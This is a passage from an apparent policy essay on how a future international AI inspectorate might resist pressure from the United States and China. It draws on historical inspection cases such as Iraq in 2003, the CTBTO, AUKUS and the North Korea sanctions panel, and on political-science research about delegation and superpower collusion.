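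Outsiders also need evidence against which to check an AI inspectorate's reports. Commercial satellites can photograph a new data centre and its cooling plant, and researchers can estimate its electricity supply, but neither method reveals what the chips are computing. Trade secrets would keep much of the inspectorate's own evidence confidential. The best-equipped outsiders would be the American and Chinese intelligence services, each eager to expose a report that the other side had distorted. Rigg recalls that the Chemical Weapons Convention rested on a similar assumption, that the two superpowers and their allies would cancel each other out. If the United States and China applied pressure jointly, neither service would have a reason to expose the distortion.

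### Iraq, 2002–03

The Iraq inspections tested all three protections against a very determined government. In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and sent inspectors back. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had run the IAEA for 16 years, led the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had replaced UNSCOM. UNMOVIC dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the IAEA, now under the Egyptian lawyer Mohamed ElBaradei, with nuclear work. The United States and Britain were massing troops nearby and maintained that Iraq was hiding all of these weapons.

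In January 2003, Blix told the council that Iraq seemed not to have genuinely accepted disarmament, which pleased Washington. On 5 February, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the council satellite pictures of what he said were Iraqis clearing a munitions site before the inspectors came. But Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, answered that the movements could just as easily have been routine.

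In *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, Blix (2003) reminded the council that by 7 March the inspectors had been at work for three months. The British Iraq Inquiry later recorded him as saying that they could inspect anywhere in the country without notice. Iraq had also begun destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Blix said that settling the remaining questions would take months, but not years. Powell replied that Iraq's steps fell short of the voluntary, active cooperation the council had demanded, according to BBC News' *Blix: Inspectors 'need months'* (2003).

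ElBaradei went further the same day. His statement, the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He rejected the claim that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. Warrick's *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (2003) noted that George W. Bush had made this claim in two major speeches. ElBaradei also told the council that letters that appeared to show Niger selling uranium to Iraq were not authentic.

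The United States had given the IAEA the letters only the month before. The agency checked them against correspondence from Niger's government, according to VOA's *ElBaradei Dismisses Allegations Iraq Tried to Import Uranium from Niger* (2003). They were crude forgeries. One had a "childlike" version of the president's signature, sources told CNN (2003), and another, dated October 2000, had the name of a foreign minister who had left office 14 years earlier.

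Four days after the meeting, the CIA's secret paper *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) accepted that ElBaradei was right about the letters, and added that the United States had expressed concern about them when it handed them over. Vice-president Dick Cheney nevertheless said on television on 16 March that ElBaradei was wrong about Iraq's nuclear programme. Bush issued an ultimatum the next day, and the inspectors left Iraq on the 18th. On the 19th, Blix presented the council with a work programme for further inspections (Blix, *Disarming Iraq*, 2003), and the bombing began within hours. American search teams later found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

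The inspectors did best on the fourth of the five tests, because they refused to endorse claims that their most powerful member state was using to justify a war. They also passed the third, because both men delivered their findings in public and in their own words. They had good access for 16 weeks, largely because the American army was on Iraq's border, and lost it when that army was about to invade. On the test of staying open, the IAEA carried on much as before, while UNMOVIC never went back to Iraq but kept an office in New York until the council closed it in 2007.

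The inspectors mostly failed the fifth test, since the invasion went ahead. Their reports may still have made it harder for Washington and London to win the council's support. The two governments had asked the council for a further resolution to support the war, but withdrew it when they could not find enough votes. The inspectors had given doubtful members a respectable reason to hold out, although France and Russia had reasons of their own. The reputation argument is limited, however, because Washington could invade without convincing the council.

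The Iraq case is strong evidence that inspectors can defy one superpower, but much weaker evidence that they could defy two. France, Russia and China all wanted the inspections to continue, so Blix and ElBaradei had powerful supporters on the Security Council whenever they contradicted Powell.

### The attempt to replace ElBaradei

ElBaradei's second term was due to end in 2005, and the United States tried to stop him from getting a third. Officially, it argued that heads of UN agencies should serve no more than two terms. The *Washington Post* reported in December 2004 that American officials were also searching intercepts of his telephone calls with Iranian diplomats for material to use against him.

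An IAEA director needs the votes of two-thirds of the Board of Governors, so Washington could have blocked Mohamed ElBaradei's reappointment with 12 of the 35 votes. It found neither the votes nor a willing rival candidate. In June 2005 it dropped its objection, and the board reappointed him by consensus. That October he and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Washington had removed Bustani only three years earlier. One explanation for the different result is reputation, since by 2005 it was clear that ElBaradei had been right about Iraq. Rigg wrote in 2007 that a campaign like the one against Bustani would by then almost certainly have met vigorous resistance. The voting rules also helped, because abstentions had not counted in the vote that removed Bustani. And the United States wanted the IAEA to report on Iran's nuclear work, so it had something to lose by fighting with the agency.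 One case is not enough to separate these causes, but it suggests that a director is hardest to remove soon after events have proved him right, which an inspectorate cannot arrange.

### Borrowed information and the interests of staff

The Niger letters also show how much inspectors depend on governments for leads. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that states often withhold intelligence about violations because sharing it could expose the spy or satellite that obtained it. States share more with an international organisation that can keep secrets. Confidential sharing makes inspectors better informed, but it also gives more influence to the few states with large intelligence services and hides the evidence from outsiders who might have spotted a problem.

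ElBaradei was lucky that the forged letters were clumsy and that Niger's government could supply genuine correspondence for comparison. Selective intelligence would be much harder to detect, because every document in it could be real. The United States and China could steer an AI inspectorate towards a Gulf laboratory just by passing on everything they knew about that laboratory and nothing about anyone else. The inspectors might then publish a report that was entirely true but covered only the country that both powers wanted to see in trouble.

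Another objection is that inspectors have interests of their own. In political science, a state that delegates a task is called the principal, and the body that carries it out with some discretion is called the agent. Agents may use that discretion to pursue larger budgets, longer careers or an easier life. Inspectors may therefore have a motive to find things suspicious, if their department grows whenever they do, or to accept the operator's explanation, if they dislike trouble.

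Barnett and Finnemore doubt that budgets explain as much as this theory implies. They point out that many NATO officials opposed enlarging their own organisation, and they put more weight on professional norms. But they also argue that the devotion to rules that makes officials hard to pressure can make them lose sight of what the organisation is for. The IAEA visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s. Despite its independence from governments, it missed a large secret weapons programme, partly because its procedures kept inspectors to those sites.

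Member states therefore have good reason to supervise an inspectorate, but they can also use that reason as an excuse to put pressure on it. Some of the American complaints about Bustani's management had a basis in fact, which made them more useful as a pretext for removing him.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The closest thing to an AI example is the dispute over the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025. The panel's 40 experts only summarise existing research, so governments have less reason to pressure them than they would inspectors. Even so, arguments about the experts' independence began almost as soon as the panel was set up.

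Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes how governments designed the UN's AI panel in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In his account, developing countries want governments to have some say in running the panel and a larger part in nominating its experts, while richer countries fiercely oppose any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 experts have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Unable to settle the details, governments adopted a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own rules. This gives the experts a good deal of freedom, but few established rules to point to when somebody pressures them. They therefore lack one of the two sources of authority that Barnett and Finnemore describe.

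*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden, criticises the panel's preliminary report. They are not hostile to the idea of a panel, since Virginia Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended creating it. The panel's report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and it includes no declarations of the experts' interests. It also warns that developers carry out many of the safety tests on their own systems, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them for its claims about what AI can do. An inspectorate that depended on tips from intelligence services would have much the same problem, because its evidence would come from interested parties.

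Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. But suspicion alone is damaging for a body without a track record. Readers who cannot tell whether funders or employers influenced a report may be only half convinced by it, even if the panel is honest.

The critics want the panel to publish records of its deliberations and to set out disagreements that the report smoothed over. They also want a standing conflict-of-interest committee that could require members to step aside, and a clear separation between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policies to promote. But the office housed the secretariat by July 2026, according to Tucker and colleagues.

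Most of these remedies would suit an inspectorate too, though it would have to keep more of its evidence secret. Their proposal that governments pay into a common pool, so that nobody can link one country's contribution to a particular result, would work less well for an inspectorate. Pooling would work for a panel whose named government donors are Germany, Japan and Spain. But if an inspectorate used the UN's scale of contributions, the United States and China, the two countries it mainly inspected, would still be the largest contributors to the pool.

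## What happens when the two powers oppose each other?

Blix and ElBaradei could contradict Washington in 2003 partly because France, Russia and China wanted the inspections to continue. Political scientists who study delegation would expect this. When several principals share an agent and want different things, they have to settle their disagreement before they can correct the agent, which leaves it some freedom to act. The freedom an AI inspectorate gained from rivalry between the United States and China would depend on which decisions the two countries had to make together.

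### A worked example

Suppose a finding can range from 0, meaning no violation, to 100, meaning a grave one. The governing board can replace a finding only if the United States and China both agree, and each prefers findings closer to its ideal. After inspectors visit a data centre in Guizhou, China wants a finding of 20, which means poor record-keeping, and the United States wants 80.

If China prefers a finding of 20 and the United States prefers 80, a finding of 60 stands because China would refuse any increase and the United States would refuse any decrease. The same is true of any other finding between 20 and 80. A finding of 90 would not stand, because both governments would prefer 80. The inspectors can therefore choose any finding within a 60-point range without being overruled.

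Suppose the two governments prefer findings of 20 and 30, perhaps because a scandal would upset a summit that both want. If the inspectors report 70, both governments would prefer a number in the twenties and overrule the finding, so the inspectors' discretion shrinks to the 10 points between 20 and 30. A director who understood this would probably report 30 in the first place, leaving the governments nothing to overrule. An inspectorate whose members have never overturned a finding may therefore be either very independent or very obedient.

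In this example, opposition between the two powers protects a finding whether or not it is true. If the evidence supports 60, a finding of 35 is as safe as a finding of 60. If the evidence supports 95, the inspectors still have to lower their finding to 80. The truth will often lie between an accusation and a denial, but this is not guaranteed.

The example also treats each finding separately, which real governments don't. Beijing might, for instance, offer to buy more American soybeans if Washington accepts a lower number on Guizhou. The inspectors are safe only as long as neither government can get the other's consent through a deal like this.

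Existing inspectorates don't always need both powers' agreement to overrule or remove someone. In 2002, China voted to keep Bustani as head of the OPCW, but its vote counted the same as any other member's, and he was removed.

### If both powers have to renew the mandate

The result changes if the inspectorate's mandate expires every year unless both powers renew it. They can no longer alter a finding, but either can close the inspectorate by letting the mandate lapse. Suppose each power prefers no inspectorate to a finding more than 25 points from its ideal.

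With ideals of 20 and 80, China will tolerate nothing above 45 and the United States nothing below 55. No number satisfies both, so one of them will let the mandate lapse whatever the inspectors report. With ideals of 20 and 30, both will tolerate anything from 5 to 45. The inspectorate then survives if it reports a number in that range, which is little help if the honest number is 70. Taking each rule by itself, these are the findings that the inspectors can safely publish:

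| Rule | The powers prefer 20 and 80 | The powers prefer 20 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A finding stands unless both overrule it | 20 to 80 | 20 to 30 |
| The mandate lapses unless both renew it | None | 5 to 45 |

A quarrel between the United States and China protects an inspectorate if its inspections continue by default when members cannot agree. If inspections stop by default, either power can end them by refusing to agree.

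The 25 points represent how much each power values having an inspectorate at all. If each would accept a finding 40 points from its ideal, findings from 40 to 60 would survive even a sharp disagreement. Keohane and Martin's argument about information matters here because a government that learns a lot about its rival from the inspectors has more reason to accept an unwelcome report.

The treaties behind the IAEA and the OPCW have no expiry date, so both are safer than bodies whose mandates must be renewed. But they still need their members to approve budgets and appoint a new director every few years. Access to sites matters most, because even a permanent AI inspectorate would in practice need China's consent for each visit to a data centre in Guizhou and the United States' consent for each visit to one in Texas.

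### What IMF loans reveal about divided principals

Inspectorates make too few contested findings for statistical analysis. But the IMF has made hundreds of loans, and political scientists have long argued over whether its staff or its largest shareholders decide who gets what. *Master or Servant* (Copelovitch 2008), an early version of a 2010 article, examines 197 short-term loans to 47 middle-income countries between 1984 and 2003. The United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France dominated the Fund in that period, with about 39 per cent of the votes between them. The staff also had considerable power, because they negotiated and drafted every loan and the executive board hardly ever amended their proposals.

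Copelovitch needed to know what the five governments wanted without inferring it from the loans themselves. As substitutes, he used how much each country's banks had lent to the borrower and how similarly the borrower and each of the five voted in the UN General Assembly. A high total meant that the five had a strong interest in the borrower, and an uneven distribution meant that they probably disagreed about it.

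The loans ranged from 15 per cent of the borrower's quota (its financial stake in the Fund) to more than 19 times the quota. When the five countries' banks had a lot at stake, the Fund's loans tended to be smaller if bank lending was unevenly spread among the five. Copelovitch argues that governments with little to lose made the keener ones settle for less. In 1997, for instance, Japan wanted generous treatment for Thailand, where its banks had lent heavily, but the other four were less enthusiastic. When the borrower had close political ties to the five, the Fund's loans tended to be larger if those ties were unevenly spread. He takes this as a sign that governments supported one another's favourites and expected the same in return.

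When the five had only a weak interest in the borrower, disagreement among them had no detectable effect on the size of the loan. Copelovitch infers that the staff had more freedom in these cases, although he had no direct measure of it. He also found little sign that disagreement affected the total number of policy conditions attached to a loan. The staff may have controlled the conditions, or bank lending and UN votes may just be poor measures of what governments wanted from the conditions.

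These results support only part of the worked example. On the loans that mattered most, disagreement led the governments to split the difference or trade favours, and it did not obviously free the staff. The staff seem to have gained their freedom because the shareholders were indifferent. That is discouraging for an AI inspectorate, because the United States and China are unlikely to be indifferent to a finding about either of them.

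A later conference paper, *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?* (Copelovitch and Powers, 2021), questions how much the United States could get from the Fund by itself. Many earlier studies had measured a borrower's importance to Washington by its votes in the UN. From 1981 to 2017, a borrower's distance from the United States in UN voting had a correlation of only -0.07 with the size of its loan and -0.03 with the strictness of the loan conditions. A raw correlation that small does not rule out influence, since economic conditions could be hiding it. But when Copelovitch and Powers controlled for economic conditions and measured political closeness by shared treaties and memberships, the evidence for American influence was still mixed, and depended on whether the other large shareholders had the same interests. If Washington mostly succeeded when its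 allies agreed with it, Stone's account of a dominant state that overrides the rules when it really wants to needs some qualification.

Lending is a limited guide to inspection. Governments can compromise more easily on the size of a loan than on a fact, although they can still haggle over whether a report should call a training run "undeclared" or "unexplained". A country also gets no IMF loan until the board approves one, whereas the IAEA's director can report missing plutonium without anyone's approval. Finally, the IMF's five large shareholders were allies judging another country's finances, but in an AI inspectorate the accused would often be one of the two main powers overseeing it.

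### An alleged nuclear test in China

In February 2026, the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna had to say publicly what its instruments had recorded. The CTBTO runs a worldwide network of stations that monitor for underground, underwater and atmospheric explosions and sample the air for radioactive traces. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

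On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The organisation's head, the Australian scientist Robert Floyd, replied the same day that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding (CTBTO, 2026). He added that the network could detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, which is roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb.

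China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, quickly made use of the statement, citing Floyd on 11 February to reject the accusation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Floyd had said that the network detected no test, but the lack of a detection could not rule out an explosion smaller than 500 tonnes. A state can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

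On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, put the explosion at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and its magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Floyd's second statement, published by the CTBTO (2026) the same day, confirmed that the network had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500-tonne level, and Floyd said nobody could determine their cause with confidence from this data alone. The coordinates he gave are nearly 60 kilometres apart. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from a Japanese foreign policy institute, notes that the United States had placed the event near Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

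Floyd's statement therefore gave each government something useful and something unwelcome. He had not confirmed a test, but he had confirmed seismic events at the minute the Americans named. According to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, China repeated its denial without commenting on the seismic events and accused Washington of political manipulation.

The CTBTO passed the first test, staying open, without difficulty. Robert Floyd was addressing the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva as usual on 23 February (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026). It also passed the third, since both statements reached the public in its own words. However, the first statement, though accurate, did not mention the two small events, and China could cite it for several days before the second one appeared. On the fourth test, the organisation endorsed neither government's version, but there is no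 public evidence that either government pressed it to sign something its staff knew to be false. A false account would have been risky because every signatory can obtain the network's raw data and check.

It did badly on access. The treaty allows on-site inspections if 30 of the 51 members of an executive council vote for them, so neither Washington nor Beijing could veto one. But that power begins only when the treaty enters into force, which requires both to ratify it. Until then, the network of sensors can operate while they disagree, but the inspections that might settle the disagreement cannot begin. VCDNP adds that the time since the alleged test would make further checking harder. On the fifth test, there is no sign that the statements changed either government's behaviour.

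The case is encouraging, but the inspectors had an easy answer, because "we cannot tell" was true and fell between the two governments' positions. Floyd would have faced a much harder choice if the sensors had recorded an unmistakable explosion. An AI inspectorate that relied on satellite pictures and electricity use would also often have to answer "we cannot tell". It could at least announce its detection limit before any dispute began, making it harder for governments to present "we saw nothing" as proof of innocence.

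### Australia's nuclear-powered submarines

The United States and China have also opposed each other at the IAEA since September 2021, when Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership. Under it, Australia is to get submarines whose reactors run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in weapons. *Dimming Prospects for U.S.-Russia Nonproliferation Cooperation* (Dalton, Hibbs and colleagues, 2024) describes Russian and Chinese attacks on the plan in several international forums.

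Inspectors can't easily count the fuel inside a submarine on patrol. The standard safeguards agreement accommodates this by letting a state take nuclear material out of ordinary inspection for military propulsion if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA. Before AUKUS, no state had completed such an arrangement, so the agency had no precedent. China argued that transferring weapons-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and fell outside the provision. The three AUKUS governments replied that the treaty allowed naval propulsion and that they would work out suitable checks with the agency.

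Much of the dispute was over who should decide. The AUKUS governments wanted to negotiate with the agency's staff and bring the result to the board. China wanted all the member states to discuss the matter first, and said the staff should not negotiate until those states had reached a consensus. Under the existing procedure, the staff could keep working unless the board stopped them, and China did not have the votes for that. If the staff had to wait for a consensus, China could have stopped them by withholding its agreement.

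The staff kept working, and in September 2022 Grossi reported to the board that he was satisfied with the three governments' engagement with the agency so far. China called the report one-sided. Later that month, China proposed a critical resolution at the agency's annual conference but withdrew it when too few governments supported it. The subject has nevertheless returned to the board's agenda repeatedly.

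The IAEA passed the first test here, and it passed the third as far as the dispute required, because its director published an assessment that China disliked. It has not yet faced the test of access, since Australia has no submarine fuel to inspect. The fourth test hardly applies, because the dispute was legal and neither side was asking the inspectors to misstate a measurement. On the fifth, the AUKUS governments promised that Australia would not enrich uranium and would receive its reactors as sealed units, but they had their own reasons to reassure neighbours, and it's hard to say how much the agency influenced these promises.

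The opposition was also lopsided. The agency's report suited the United States and its allies, who have many votes in Vienna, so Grossi had plenty of support when he displeased China. If the agency had reported that the arrangement could not work, that would have been better evidence of its independence.

### The end of the North Korea panel

In 2024, a disagreement among great powers closed a monitoring body. The UN Security Council had set up a Panel of Experts in 2009 to help a committee of its members monitor sanctions on North Korea. The secretary-general appointed the panel's eight members, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The panel had no right to inspect anything inside North Korea. It investigated smuggling and arms deals using information from governments, companies and shipping records, and published what it found.

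The sanctions have no expiry date, but the Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes the negotiations over the 2024 renewal. The United States circulated a first draft in late February. China wanted to drop the panel's midterm report and to require the sanctions committee to endorse the panel's reports before the Council received them. Since the committee consisted of the Council's members and worked by consensus, the endorsement requirement would have let any member hold back a finding. Russia wanted the sanctions to expire every year unless the Council renewed them.

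Most members opposed these changes, but the American draft still made some concessions. It kept the midterm report but made it confidential, with only an oral briefing for the UN's other members, and it offered a review of whether the sanctions were still appropriate. South Korea had asked for wording to confirm that the panel could report on individual incidents such as missile launches, a power that some of the panel's own experts disputed. After China and Russia objected, the draft included only a request that the panel keep the committee "informed". Even before the vote, the need for renewal had thus begun to restrict what the panel could publish.

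On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed a draft resolution to renew the mandate of the UN panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea. China abstained, and the other 13 members of the Security Council voted in favour. CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) records that the mandate ran out at the end of April. Russia said that the panel had stopped doing its job properly and that the sanctions no longer matched conditions on the ground. In a joint statement published by the Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN (2024), the United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain accused Russia of trying to silence investigations into violations by North Korea and by Russia itself, which was seeking North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

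The panel failed the first test because Russia could close it by refusing one renewal. It never had much access to lose. For most of its life it did well on the third test, publishing long, detailed reports that embarrassed several governments. Nothing suggests it failed the fourth by endorsing a claim it knew to be false. It had a modest effect on what states did. Some companies and ports became more careful, but North Korea kept building missiles.

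The disagreement among the five permanent members that ended the panel monitoring the sanctions left the sanctions themselves in place. Russia could not lift them because that would have taken a new resolution, which the United States could veto. The panel, however, expired unless it was renewed. Russia evidently understood this difference, since it proposed an expiry date for the sanctions too.

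The opponents in this case were the United States and Russia, and China only abstained, so it is weak evidence of how far Beijing would go against an inspectorate it disliked. The rule would have worked the same way for any permanent member. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team. It can publish without Russia's permission, but Moscow can dismiss its reports more easily than a UN panel's because all 11 governments are on one side.

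### Reports without decisions

If the United States and China are too opposed to overrule a finding together, they will usually also be too opposed to act on it. If a penalty for the Guizhou data centre needs the consent of both, China will refuse, and the finding of 60 will stand with no consequences. The inspectors can therefore expect to pass the third test but fail the fifth.

The Security Council's record on North Korea fits this pattern. The Council last imposed new sanctions in December 2017, although the panel reported further violations for six more years. In May 2022, after a series of missile launches, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to tighten the sanctions.

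No member of the IAEA's board has a veto, so the board can act over a great power's objection. In June 2022 it called on Iran to cooperate with inspectors over three undeclared sites, even though Russia and China voted against the resolution. But the board cannot impose sanctions, and Iran responded by disconnecting some of the agency's cameras. Dalton and colleagues note that Russia, which had once helped to put pressure on Iran, did not protest and instead blamed the resolution. An inspected state with a great power behind it can therefore punish the inspectors for a decision by reducing what they can see, and China or the United States could do so without a protector.

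Governments can write a default rule for penalties as well. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a "snapback", under which the old UN sanctions would return if a party to the deal complained of serious violations, unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025. The sanctions returned that September, but Russia and China rejected the result as legally void.

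An AI agreement could include a similar mechanism. For example, a finding of an undeclared training run could automatically suspend chip exports to the operator unless the governing board voted otherwise. But an automatic penalty would make each finding much more damaging to the accused, giving it a stronger reason to keep the inspectors out or bargain with its rival over what they reported. Iran also accepted the snapback as the weaker party, in exchange for relief from sanctions that were badly damaging its economy. The United States and China would be accepting automatic penalties against themselves, and neither is under comparable pressure to do so.

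## What happens when great powers press together against a third country?

The United States and the Soviet Union spent most of the Cold War trying to weaken each other, but from the 1960s they also worked together to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain how the two rivals managed this in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). Their theory is the closest political science has come to an account of joint pressure.

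### Why rivals collude

Most accounts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty describe it either as a cartel, in which the superpowers forced a discriminatory rule on everyone else, or as a grand bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. Coe and Vaynman use a game-theoretic model to argue that the treaty needed both coercion and voluntary agreement. Most countries would rather live in a world with few nuclear states than in one with many, so they comply willingly if they expect others to do the same. A few want nuclear weapons regardless, and the superpowers have to coerce them, which is feasible only because there are so few.

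Suppose 40 countries could build a bomb, and the superpowers are willing to coerce at most 10 of them. If 35 willingly go without one, the superpowers can coerce the other five. If only 20 do, the superpowers can coerce 10 of the holdouts, but the other 10 can still arm. Their neighbours, who had complied because they assumed nobody nearby would arm, then start to reconsider. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the benefits and the threats depend on each other. It also suggests that inspectors are useful because they can give the willing 35 the evidence they want that the rest are keeping to the rules.

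Neither superpower could prevent the spread of nuclear weapons alone. If Washington cut off a country that wanted the bomb, Moscow could offer it protection and gain an ally. Coe and Vaynman argue that the two had to act together to share the burden and avoid being exploited. They call this collusion rather than cooperation because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of other states. The collusion began late because, until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting certain friends have nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers changed their minds after seeing how difficult newly nuclear allies could be, as France was for Washington and China for Moscow.

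Coe and Vaynman tested the theory against data they compiled on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and found that the reactions fitted the model's predictions. They also document that both superpowers pressured reluctant governments and that neither offered "assistance, reassurance, or any support" to those seeking a bomb. They conclude that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had doubted. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only five countries have joined the four that had the bomb in 1963, although dozens could build one. It is hard to know how many would have done so without the treaty. Coe and Vaynman's data cover what governments did, so they provide little evidence about whether the inspectors' reports on the targeted states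 were honest.

Historians have accepted that the superpowers colluded more readily than they have accepted Coe and Vaynman's explanation for it. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), a collection of reviews, Leopoldo Nuti of Roma Tre University agrees that the superpowers colluded once they had settled the treaty's most contentious wording. But he thinks Coe and Vaynman treat proliferation as separate from the rest of the Cold War. In his view, the superpowers came to terms because the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear strength, each could now destroy the other, and they needed to stabilise Europe and above all to keep the bomb from West Germany. Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, likes the theory but asks where earlier cooperation fits into it. The superpowers had helped to create the IAEA by 1957 and agreed a partial ban on nuclear tests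 in 1963, when, according to Coe and Vaynman, they were still tempted to arm their allies.

Nuti also objects that the model divides the world too neatly into nuclear and non-nuclear states and cannot explain why the superpowers pressed some countries hard and left others alone. He cites Balazs Szalontai's research on Soviet policy towards India. In the late 1960s a Soviet diplomat at the UN said that the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. When India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it, partly because a nuclear India might help balance China. The United States was also selective. After failing to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, it settled for asking them not to test or reveal their weapons.

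On Coe and Vaynman's account, the United States and China might start to collude over AI after a few alarming experiences with allies that had their own frontier AI, while on Nuti's they would first have to feel vulnerable to each other and want a settlement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar argument by Boudreaux, who thinks a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what "AI stability" would mean. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Maddux's collection, notes that Coe and Vaynman built their model for two superpowers, and asks whether China would want to collude with Washington as the Soviet Union did.

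### Writing the rules of inspection

Collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union also shaped what nuclear inspectors could do. Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. When the two superpowers presented identical drafts of the treaty in Geneva in August 1967, they left this article blank because American allies were resisting it.

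Six West European countries already had a joint nuclear organisation, Euratom, with its own inspectors. Its members without nuclear weapons wanted to keep that system. They feared that IAEA inspectors from the Soviet bloc would steal industrial secrets, and that their companies would be at a disadvantage against those of nuclear-armed France, which would not have to accept inspections under the treaty. Moscow wanted the IAEA in charge, and replied that Euratom amounted to West Germany and its friends inspecting themselves. Scheinman (2021) observes that Soviet leaders understood well the benefits of barring German or Japanese weapons, and that these benefits brought the superpowers together only a few years after the Cuban missile crisis.

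Much of the bargaining over the Non-Proliferation Treaty depended on a few people. *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, by William Potter and Sarah Bidgood in War on the Rocks, describes how the American negotiator George Bunn and his Soviet counterpart, Roland Timerbaev, agreed on the scope of IAEA inspections during a hike by Lake Geneva. Other governments complained of "superpower collusion", but they had some influence over the result. The complete draft of January 1968 let states reach safeguards agreements with the IAEA "individually or together with other States", so Euratom's members could negotiate as a group. They did so in 1973 and kept Euratom's own inspectors, whose work the IAEA would check.

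The countries with the most to inspect also bargained over the details. In 1970 and 1971, an IAEA committee wrote the model agreement for all members without nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan, which had large civilian industries to protect, helped secure a rule that confined routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in declared plants. The rule was a reasonable safeguard against industrial spying, but it contributed to the narrow procedures under which inspectors later missed Iraq's secret programme. Joint pressure had got the inspectors into Western Europe, but West European countries consented in return for limits on what the inspectors could see.

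An AI agreement might go the same way. If the United States and China insisted on inspections in South Korea or the Gulf, those governments would probably ask for protection of trade secrets. The resulting rules would apply in the United States and China too. Both powers might welcome this, since the restrictions they conceded would also protect their own laboratories.

### South Africa's test site

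In 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union, without using an inspectorate, stopped what looked like South African preparations for a nuclear test. On 3 and 4 July, a Soviet satellite photographed a site in the Kalahari Desert where South Africa had dug two shafts. The Soviet Union told the United States on 6 August and asked it to intervene. The United States checked the claim with its own satellites, and it and its allies put heavy diplomatic pressure on South Africa. President Carter announced on 23 August that South Africa had denied any intention of developing nuclear explosives, and the test did not go ahead.

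It is unclear who found the site first. In an essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Bidgood notes that declassified documents date the first American pictures to 4 July, a month before the Soviet warning, though nobody had established when American analysts looked at them. The Soviet Union probably knew where to point its satellite because it had a spy in the South African navy, and sharing the pictures put him at risk. Meanwhile, the Soviet press was accusing the United States and its allies of helping South Africa get the bomb.

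The success was limited, because South Africa went on to build six bombs. IAEA inspectors saw the remains of the programme only after the country had given up the bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. In 1977 South Africa was not yet a member, so the agency had no right to inspect the site and no finding for anyone to influence. Each superpower relied on its own intelligence rather than the other's claims. That protected South Africa from a false accusation by one of them, but it would not have helped if both had wanted to make one.

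If the United States and China wanted to stop an AI project in a third country, they might do it without an inspectorate. Each could track chip shipments and watch for new power stations, and together they could share findings through their incident channel and cut off supplies. They would need inspectors only if they wanted evidence from inside the facility or support from governments that distrusted both of them.

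### North Korea and Iran

In two nuclear cases, the United States and China both wanted a dispute settled while the IAEA still had questions to answer.

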